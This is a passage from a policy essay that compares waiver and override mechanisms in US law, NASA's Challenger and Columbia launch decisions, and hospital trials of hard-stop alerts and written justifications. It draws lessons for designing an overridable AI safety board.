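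He signed a full waiver for Turkey on the same day. The White House's 2024 determination had required the secretary of state to send Congress a "Memorandum of Justification" with the decision. Its 2025 determination for Turkey mentions no memorandum and states the national-interest finding in one sentence. The law still required a justification, so one may have reached Congress separately.

The next list was due by 30 June 2025 and the waivers by 30 September. The Stimson Center reports that the list came out on 19 February 2026. Until then, nobody outside the government could say which countries the ban should have been covering. The waivers appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 6 March, more than five months into the fiscal year they applied to.

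Critics of an overridable veto would predict a less senior signature, a shorter justification and a missed deadline after fifteen years of waivers. But one would expect the same from an administration that cares less about this law than the last one did. Two years of decisions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

An administration can also avoid a waiver by leaving a country off the list. Saudi Arabia was not on the 2019 list, although the State Department's report that year noted claims that the Saudis had paid, trained and supported Sudanese fighters in Yemen who included children aged 14 to 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2022). Who decides when a rule applies can therefore matter as much as who decides when to waive it.

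### The Endangered Species Committee

The Endangered Species Act comes closer to a veto by experts. Before a federal agency approves a dam or an oil well, it must consult government biologists, who judge whether the project is likely to jeopardise a protected species. If it is, and they find no acceptable alternative, the agency cannot lawfully go ahead.

In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee that can grant exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. It consists of six senior federal officials, including the interior and agriculture secretaries, and one person from each affected state. To grant an exemption, at least five members must vote that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters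 to a region or the nation, and that the applicant has followed the process in good faith. An exemption normally comes with measures to reduce the harm.

Agencies and other applicants started this process only about six times before 2026, and three cases reached a vote. In January 1979 the committee refused to exempt Tellico but exempted Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming. Later that year, Congress passed a law allowing Tellico to go ahead. In 1992 the committee exempted 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl. Environmental groups sued, claiming that White House staff had privately lobbied committee members, and the next administration dropped the exemption request.

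The committee granted two exemptions in its first 47 years, so the override did not become routine. The demanding tests, the number of votes required and the public process probably discouraged most agencies from applying, and many could proceed with their projects by accepting changes that the biologists proposed.

An exemption is much easier to get if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security, because the law says that the committee "shall grant" it. WTOP News' *Judge won’t block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026) reported that no defence secretary had ever used this power, but one did shortly afterwards.

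On 13 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding for all oil and gas exploration, development and production in the federal programme for the Gulf of Mexico. *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that he said lawsuits over endangered species discouraged drilling and so weakened the country during its war with Iran. The committee unanimously approved the exemption on 31 March.

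The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that it had to grant the exemption without the usual application and tests. On that reading, its vote was a formality from the first use. However, Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) says it is unclear whether the law requires the normal process as well as the defence secretary's finding.

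In 2025 the biologists found that drilling could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remained, unless companies took precautions such as measures to prevent ship strikes. Companies followed these rules and kept producing oil. Earthjustice, which opposes the exemption, says in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the government had not denied a single permit in the Gulf because of the Act. Hegseth argued from the risk of future court rulings, which is a much looser standard than an immediate threat.

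The exemption also made outside review harder. Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* reports that in June a federal court in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the biologists' 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it irrelevant. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a court in Washington later dismissed three suits against the exemption itself because they belonged in an appeals court. By then, environmental groups had withdrawn their petitions in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that has the case, though they could still appeal the Washington ruling. The remaining challenge in the Fifth Circuit, brought by oil and gas interests, concerns whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption. The court will hear it in January 2027.

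### What an expiry date does

The three laws differ in almost everything that an override clause would have to settle.

| Law | Who signs | How often | Reasons required | Who reads them | When the waiver ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem embassy | President | Every six months | Need to protect national security, with a report on the effects | Congress, in advance | After six months |
| Child soldiers | President, or secretary of state under a delegation | Every year | National interest and, since 2019, proof of steps by the foreign government | Committees of Congress and the public | With the fiscal year |
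| Endangered species, ordinary route | At least five committee members | Twice in 47 years | Findings on alternatives, benefits, importance and good faith | The public and appeals courts | Normally never |
| Endangered species, national security route | Defence secretary, then the committee | Once | National security | The public and appeals courts | When the activities end |

The number of waivers signed is therefore a bad measure of whether waiving a rule has become a habit. The forty Jerusalem waivers all carried out one policy about one building. The one order for the Gulf covers existing leases and new ones issued until about 2029, and the biologists assumed that a lease could last 40 years. A permanent waiver can't become a habit, because nobody has to sign it again, but it does more to remove the rule than habitually signing temporary ones would.

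Because waivers expire, opponents have a regular date on which to object, and a new president can drop a policy by doing nothing. Biden used the yearly decision on child soldiers to withhold aid from countries that Trump had exempted, such as Afghanistan and Iraq. But expiry can also make renewal a habit, because officials who must produce the same document every six months will naturally start from the last one.

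The child soldiers law handles renewals better than the embassy law, at least on paper. Each year brings a new list, and the president must certify that the foreign government is making progress. Under the embassy law, the president had to answer the same question every time, and the answer could stay the same for decades. An override clause for a safety board could make each renewal depend on new evidence. For example, a president who had let a training run continue for three months despite the board's refusal could renew the override only after the board reported on what the run had shown so far and he responded to the report.

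### Laws that Congress may have meant presidents to waive

Routine waivers aren't necessarily a failure, because legislators sometimes want to take a popular position and leave the president to deal with the consequences. The embassy law fits this description fairly well. Almost everyone in Congress voted for it, presidents could renew the waiver without limit, and Congress did not remove the waiver in the nineteen years presidents used it. But limiting each waiver to six months would be an odd choice if members had expected the embassy to stay in Tel Aviv indefinitely.

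Trump signed a new sanctions law in mid-September 2026 and waived its main tariffs and sanctions concerning Russia a month later, before they took effect, according to Geo News' *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026). His waiver has no end date. Representative Don Beyer said it defied "clear congressional intent", but the law let the president waive the sanctions simply by telling Congress that they were not in the national interest. The law was too new for repeated use to explain the waiver, though officials who have drafted many waivers under other laws may find the next one easier.

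Congress's reaction to waivers is a better guide to its intentions than the number of waivers. It tightened the child soldiers law after presidents had routinely waived it for a decade, which suggests that many members had wanted presidents to be more selective. Congress may have to make a similar choice about endangered species. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider whether a national security finding could now exempt drilling elsewhere, water projects or fishing. A defence secretary could legally have tried this at any time since 1978, but the next one will have an existing order to use as a model.

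## The launch constraints waived before the Challenger accident

Congress still learns of a waiver when a president lets the secretary of state sign it. In 1985, by contrast, a NASA project manager repeatedly waived a block on space shuttle launches, and the officials who gave final approval for those launches did not know the block existed. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

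President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the trouble with the joint back to tests in 1977.

### The joint and its O-rings

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster as a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. Workers assembled these joints, called field joints, at the launch site. Another joint with two O-rings connected the case to the nozzle.

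Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the field joint tighter. In the 1977 test, the metal parts bent away from each other instead, so the rubber rings had to spring outwards to keep the gap closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design but used thicker shims and larger rings.

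By December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the programme needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later said that people in the programme had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Requiring a senior official's signature did not help much because Weeks did not think he was accepting a serious risk.

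### The constraint of July 1985

Hot gas had first eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. On that basis, NASA called the erosion acceptable.

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that had launched in April. The first O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which Marshall's records date to 10 July.

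Under a 1980 Marshall memo, a serious problem constrained launches until engineers had fixed it or had enough evidence that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the Rogers Commission. He asked whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. Damage that was a reason to stop the next flight under the memo could therefore become part of the experience that justified flying again.

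Mulloy also had the power to lift the constraint. "You put it on and you take it off," Rogers said to him at a hearing, and Mulloy agreed. He consulted Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor and presented the technical case for flying to him. Both men were responsible for having the boosters ready, so nobody independent of the project had to approve the decision.

Mulloy said he lifted the constraint each time based on what had been presented at the Flight Readiness Reviews, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. The table draws on the Rogers Commission's record of these reviews. NASA's flight labels do not follow the order in which the missions flew.

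| Flight | Launch | What the reviews heard beforehand | O-ring damage on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | A stronger leak check would prevent a repeat, and the second ring could survive the expected erosion | Heat damage but no erosion |
| 51-I | 27 August | No damage to the nozzle O-rings on 51-F | Erosion in one nozzle joint |
| 51-J | 3 October | Erosion "within experience base" | None |
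| 61-A | 30 October | O-ring performance "nominal" | Erosion in a nozzle joint, and gas past the first ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | 26 November | Nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" | Erosion in both nozzle joints, with gas past the first ring in one |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" | Erosion in a nozzle joint and a field joint |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January | "No 61-C flight anomalies" | A field joint failed |

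The waiver for 51-F rested on a real engineering argument. Technicians tested the O-rings by pumping air between them, and engineers concluded that the putty had held the air in, hiding a ring that could not seal. Doubling the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. Thiokol also calculated that if the first ring failed anyway, the second would erode by at most 0.075 inches, and tests suggested that a ring could still seal after eroding by 0.125 inches.

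But the higher-pressure test left holes in the putty, and hot gas could shoot through them at the O-rings. The share of flights with damage or gas leakage at the nozzle O-rings rose from 12% at the original test pressure to 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that the original data behind the erosion calculation were scattered by a factor of two in either direction. Mulloy said he had not known this.

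Mulloy had also placed the constraint on the nozzle joint, where the second ring had eroded, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the calculation had been wrong for one joint, he should have doubted it for the other. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had made a similar point in a memo on 31 July 1985, warning that the same damage in a field joint could cause "loss of human life".

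Mulloy did hold back a flight in 1983. After a nozzle eroded severely, he refused to fly the next shuttle with the nozzles it had, so NASA rolled the shuttle back from the launch pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the flight by about two months. A manager who can lift his own stop will sometimes enforce it, at least when the danger looks new and a replacement part is available.

### What senior managers knew

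NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but Marshall did not. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme there, nor Jesse Moore, who headed it in Washington, knew of the constraint or the six recorded waivers. Mulloy said everyone had known about the O-ring problem, but when Ride asked whether he had ever told the officials at the higher reviews that he had waived a launch constraint, he said no. On 2 July, eight days before the date on the constraint, he had told headquarters that the April damage was a closed problem.

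Headquarters already knew a good deal about the O-rings. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed its officials on the full history of the damage. They called for faster work on a solution but said it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that headquarters should have required repairs before the next flight. Reporting the waivers might therefore not have stopped the launches, but it would have made it harder for senior managers to treat the problem as one that Marshall was handling.

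By Challenger's last flight, the records wrongly showed the O-ring problem behind the launch constraint as closed. Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and in December Thiokol asked it to close the O-ring entries. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission he did so "because I was asked to". Mulloy and Wear said they had rejected the idea, but nobody answered Thiokol's letter, and on 23 January staff marked the problem closed. Challenger flew five days later without a recorded waiver. Mulloy testified that he had still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it. He also testified that at a meeting on the afternoon before the launch he had reported no constraints on the boosters.

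### The night before the launch

That same afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second, and their tests had shown that cold rubber is slow to spring back. At 100°F an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

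Thiokol raised the problem with NASA by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood the company to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to take the matter higher.

On a second call that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight. Mulloy disputed the evidence. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch.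 The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that several Thiokol engineers still strongly opposed launching.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The comparison covered only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage was more common at lower temperatures, since it had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. The commission put Challenger's joint temperature at 31°F.

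Hardy's position had given Thiokol something close to a veto, but NASA didn't have to override it because Thiokol withdrew its objection under pressure. A president could likewise press a safety board's members until they changed their vote. There would be no override order, and the record would show only that the board had approved. To prevent this, the board would have to send its first vote and the reasons for it to Congress before anyone could ask it to reconsider.

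Another objection was not made clear. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried about ice on the launch pad and told NASA that it could not assure that flying was safe. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that Aldrich took this as a concern and not as a request to stop. Moore said he had not heard about either company's concerns until after the accident.

### Explanations of why NASA kept flying

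The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations in depth, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that the managers had been following NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers.

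Vaughan called what had happened the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers find something the design did not allow for, such as a scorched O-ring. They analyse it, decide the risk is acceptable and fly again. The accepted damage then becomes the standard for judging the next case, so slightly worse damage looks like a small change. The people involved believe throughout that they are doing careful work, even though the last decision looks reckless to outsiders who compare it with the original design.

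A competing explanation is that managers understood the danger better than this and took the risk because of pressure to fly. NASA wanted to reach 24 shuttle flights a year. Boisjoly and his colleague Robert Ebeling had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that Thiokol could lose its contract if it didn't solve the problem soon. In October Ebeling began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". By December he thought Thiokol should ship no more motors, though he told the commission that he had not said so to the right people.

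Vaughan's account explains the 1985 waivers better than pressure does. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights continuing under normal conditions, because tests suggested the second ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. Pressure better explains the night before the launch, when the engineers objected and their managers overruled them to satisfy an important customer. Vaughan's conclusion that managers followed the rules is also hard to reconcile with Marshall's failure to report the constraint to Houston.

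The two explanations call for different protections. Having to sign an override might make an official hesitate if he is acting under pressure, but it gives him no reason to hesitate if he sincerely believes the risk is small. A limit set in advance would help more in that second case. For example, any erosion of a second ring could ground the shuttle until engineers had changed the joint.

### The independent technical authority

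In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept the strikes, much as it had accepted O-ring damage.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) proposed taking the power to waive technical standards away from the people who ran the shuttle programme and giving it solely to an independent technical authority. The authority would also set those standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. For a programme manager, this would have been a hard stop. The board found that shuttle managers had relied on layers of regulation in place of "the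 fundamentals of safety", so it did not think more rules would be enough.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, Rex Geveden. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that even the least influential employee was now no more than two complaints away from him, but that fully implementing the authority had been his biggest challenge. After the first shuttle flight since Columbia, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority's work into NASA's existing engineering organisations. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine (NASA, *Technical Authority FAQs*). If a technical authority disagrees with a programme manager, the dispute can go up to the administrator, who can overrule the authority. In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether this arrangement met the Columbia investigators'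 intent (NASA, 2018).

The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, by then Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both said NASA should first redesign parts of the fuel tank that might shed foam. Griffin, the head of the agency, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The public knew of their objection before the launch on 4 July, and the crew returned safely. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, but he had heard the objection directly from Scolese and O'Connor and had openly taken responsibility for the decision.

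In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on Boeing's Starliner capsule, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home, but NASA's engineers disagreed among themselves for weeks. At the formal review in August, every NASA organisation favoured sending the capsule back empty, so the administrator did not have to overrule anyone.

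William Lucas, Marshall's director in 1986, defended leaving such decisions to lower levels, telling The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that there were hundreds of them and that NASA had always made decisions at various levels. He had a point, because a president could not personally consider every exemption in an AI project either. But Mulloy granted waivers for a part whose failure could kill the crew, while he was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. An override clause could let managers grant minor exemptions but leave to the president any decision to override the board's refusal. It would also have to stop managers from reclassifying a refusal as a technical problem that they could close themselves.

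## Hospital trials of hard stops and of overrides that need a reason

Researchers can test in hospitals how a stricter rule changes people's decisions. They can't rerun the shuttle flights of 1985 to find out whether such a rule would have led NASA to ground the fleet. Many doctors order drugs through software that checks each prescription for problems, such as an allergy or a bad combination with another drug. Researchers can program this software to warn some doctors and block others, assign the versions at random, and compare what the two groups do over hundreds of prescriptions.

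A soft stop warns the doctor and lets him continue once he has acknowledged the warning, often with a reason. It works like a veto that a president could override with one click, because it holds the order only until the doctor who placed it releases it. A hard stop blocks the order. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) also applies the term to blocks that a third party can lift, such as a pharmacist whom the doctor has to call. Those blocks are overridable vetoes, so some of the medical evidence on "hard stops" concerns the kind of power that a safety board might have.

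### How often doctors override warnings, and how often they are right

Doctors override most of the warnings they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and doctors who later checked the records against published guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study, so a high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are ignoring correct warnings.

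The share of overrides that reviewers approved depended heavily on the type of warning. For allergy warnings, it was at least 63.4%, and doctors often explained that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interaction warnings, it ranged from 0% to 95%. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes a similar difference among nearly 340,000 warnings that hospital clinicians overrode in three years. The clinicians were nearly always right to override warnings about allergies and duplicate drugs, but usually wrong to override warnings about the patient's kidneys or age.

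Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients. Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased harmful drug effects in all five.

### Whether repeated warnings wear doctors down

Medical researchers call the usual explanation "alert fatigue". Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, say it happens when excessive or irrelevant warnings lead people to ignore, overlook or override warnings regardless of their importance. Researchers studying false alarms in aviation and nuclear power plants once called a similar problem the cry-wolf effect.

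Clinicians seem to pay less attention to each warning when they receive many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues that found this pattern across patient visits. It also describes a large academic medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

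That hospital's figures also show why an override rate cannot measure fatigue. If 92% of alerts don't matter, a doctor with perfect judgement would override 92% of them. A doctor who had stopped reading the alerts and overrode 92% at random would have the same rate, but would miss about eleven in twelve of the alerts that mattered.

Researchers have rarely tried to tell these two doctors apart. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That would also be a sensible test for a safety board's refusals, if there were ever enough of them.

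There is less evidence that doctors' attention to the same warning declines over the years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning for patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of these warnings in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. The warning was specific and fairly rare, appearing about 600 times in its busiest year. These averages show no general decline in attention, though they could hide individual doctors who became careless while new ones arrived.

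Removing some warnings doesn't always restore clinicians' attention to the rest. In one before-and-after test, clinicians stopped receiving drug-interaction warnings of intermediate severity. The share of orders on which they accepted a warning rose by 2.1 percentage points, to only 7.4%.

Overload and habituation are different problems. A doctor who gets dozens of warnings a day may have no time to read them. That will not happen to a president who receives three refusals a year, but he could still get used to overriding the board because nothing bad happened the last time. The medical evidence for habituation is weaker than the popularity of the phrase "alert fatigue" might suggest.

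### A block that was hard to get around

In 2010 Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues published a trial of a much stronger check on one combination of drugs. The drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim). Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. According to Penn Medicine, which includes the university's hospitals, the control group kept the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. The other group faced a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

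| Group | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pharmacist intervention | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |

After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth as high with the block as without it. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than a twentieth to a third. The ten-minute limit may also have understated the pharmacists' effect, since it excluded doctors who changed their minds after a later conversation.

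The university's ethics review board ended the trial early, after four patients in the group with the block had waited for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine said none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people".

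If the clinicians facing the block had behaved like the control group, they would have left the drug off after about 26 of their 194 alerts. They did so after 111, or about 85 more, with one serious delay for every 21 extra changes. Whether the extra changes justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which can't be determined from a count of orders. Some of the changes may not have been improvements, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would also have counted as a success.

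The delays occurred even though clinicians could get past the block and reordered the drug within ten minutes of 43% of the alerts. An overridable veto can therefore do the same damage as a hard stop when the people who ought to override it don't. A cautious president might accept a mistaken refusal to avoid blame for signing the order, although supporters of such vetoes tend to worry about a president who overrides too easily.

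The review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the control group with the usual arrangement would be unethical. Sensible experts had badly underestimated the block's side effects, and they found out only because someone was checking. A safety board for AI would need a similar check on the side effects of its refusals, preferably by people who did not vote for those refusals.

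Requiring a response without making it inconvenient seems to achieve much less. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied alerts about combining warfarin with a common class of painkillers. An alert that clinicians had to answer did no better than a passive one. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an acknowledgement alone adds little.

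### What other hard stops have achieved

Powers and colleagues found 32 articles on hard stops in the broader medical sense. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how clinicians delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. For example, some hospitals reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, and others reported fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

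Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, the two worked about equally well. None compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the literature contains much more evidence on whether hard stops change behaviour than on whether they make patients safer.

The wider research on computerised alerts has serious weaknesses. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) examined 13 randomised trials and found that only two had concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against bias. Most of the other studies compared a hospital before and after a change, and few of those accounted for seasonal changes in illness and prescribing.

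However, the differences between levels of alert can be very large. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's software intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The reminders were close to useless, but some of the gap between levels may reflect the seriousness of the errors, because the hospital did not assign the levels at random.

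Clinicians sometimes work around a hard stop. One hospital system required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue with a standard form. TechTarget reports that doctors stopped using the form, and the records did not improve. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily when the designers had consulted them and kept fixing problems. In one case, acceptance was probably higher because the stops were rare.

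Emergency exceptions have a similar weakness. Many hospitals keep medicines in locked electronic cabinets that open once a pharmacist has checked the prescription, but nurses can use an override to take a drug without waiting for that check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, found that nurses often used the override when nothing was urgent, partly because of queues at the cabinet and confusion about what the rules allowed. One proposed remedy is to allow the override only for particular medical reasons. A president's override clause could likewise list the emergencies that qualify for its emergency route.

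### Making doctors write a justification

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether having to give reasons changes doctors' decisions when they remain free to choose. Antibiotics do not help against colds or flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the published plan for the trial, points out that teaching doctors the guidelines may do little good if they already know them.

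The trial covered 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and 248 clinicians, all of whom received some teaching on the guidelines at the start. The researchers randomised whole practices, so that colleagues in the same office would not be in different groups. Each practice received none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months:

- suggested alternatives: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics;
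- accountable justification: the doctor had to type a reason for the antibiotic, which would appear in the patient's record;
- peer comparison: the doctor received regular emails comparing his rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers.

Under the second intervention, a doctor who typed no reason could still prescribe the antibiotic, but the record would then say "no justification given". If the doctor cancelled the antibiotic, no note would be added.

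The table gives the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic when the diagnosis did not call for one.

| Intervention | At the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that in the control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | not applicable |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
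| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The control practices improved by 11 points without any of the three interventions, perhaps because of the teaching or because the doctors knew that researchers were monitoring them. In a simple before-and-after study, the whole fall of 18 points would have been attributed to the written justification. The controlled estimate of its effect is 7 points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9, which is still substantial for a requirement that left every doctor free to prescribe.

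The effect also lasted throughout the trial. The 5.2% was the rate in the eighteenth month, so the doctors had not learned to type a few words and carry on as before. But they didn't see the prompt very often. The trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits in 18 months, about four per clinician per month, and the doctors prescribed antibiotics at fewer than a quarter of them. On average, a clinician would have had to justify one of these prescriptions less than once a month. A president would override a safety board even less often, so in this respect the antibiotic trial is a better guide to his behaviour than the drug warnings that doctors see all day.

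After the first few prompts, doctors also knew before they saw a patient that prescribing an antibiotic for a cold would require a written reason. Lerner and Tetlock's review favours this order, in which people know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision.

### After the prompts stopped

The researchers ended the interventions and measured prescribing again a year later (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*). According to USC Price School, the rate of inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among doctors who had had to justify their prescriptions, and from 4.8% to 6.3% among those who had received peer comparisons. In control practices, it fell from about 14% to 12%. The starting figures differ a little from those reported at the end of the trial, but the justification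 group's advantage over the controls clearly shrank, from about eight percentage points to about two.

The doctors behaved differently while they had to write the note, but most of the difference disappeared once they no longer had to. The effect of comparing doctors with their colleagues lasted better. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the comparison may have made careful prescribing part of the doctors' "professional self-image". The researchers cautioned that the participants were volunteers from selected clinics, and advised institutions to consider keeping such measures long term.

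This suggests that a few years of written overrides would not teach a White House to respect its safety board. The requirement would have to remain in force, and if a president could suspend it, the benefit would probably disappear quickly. A president eventually passed the yearly decision on child soldiers to his secretary of state, which shows how easily such a duty can weaken even if Congress does not repeal it.

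### Empty and false reasons

With most prescribing software, doctors only have to pick a reason from a list. Poly and colleagues found that the most common choices were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Some doctors picked "other" and typed nothing. These answers may be true, but they take almost no thought, and they resemble the stock explanations British companies give for keeping a board chair too long.

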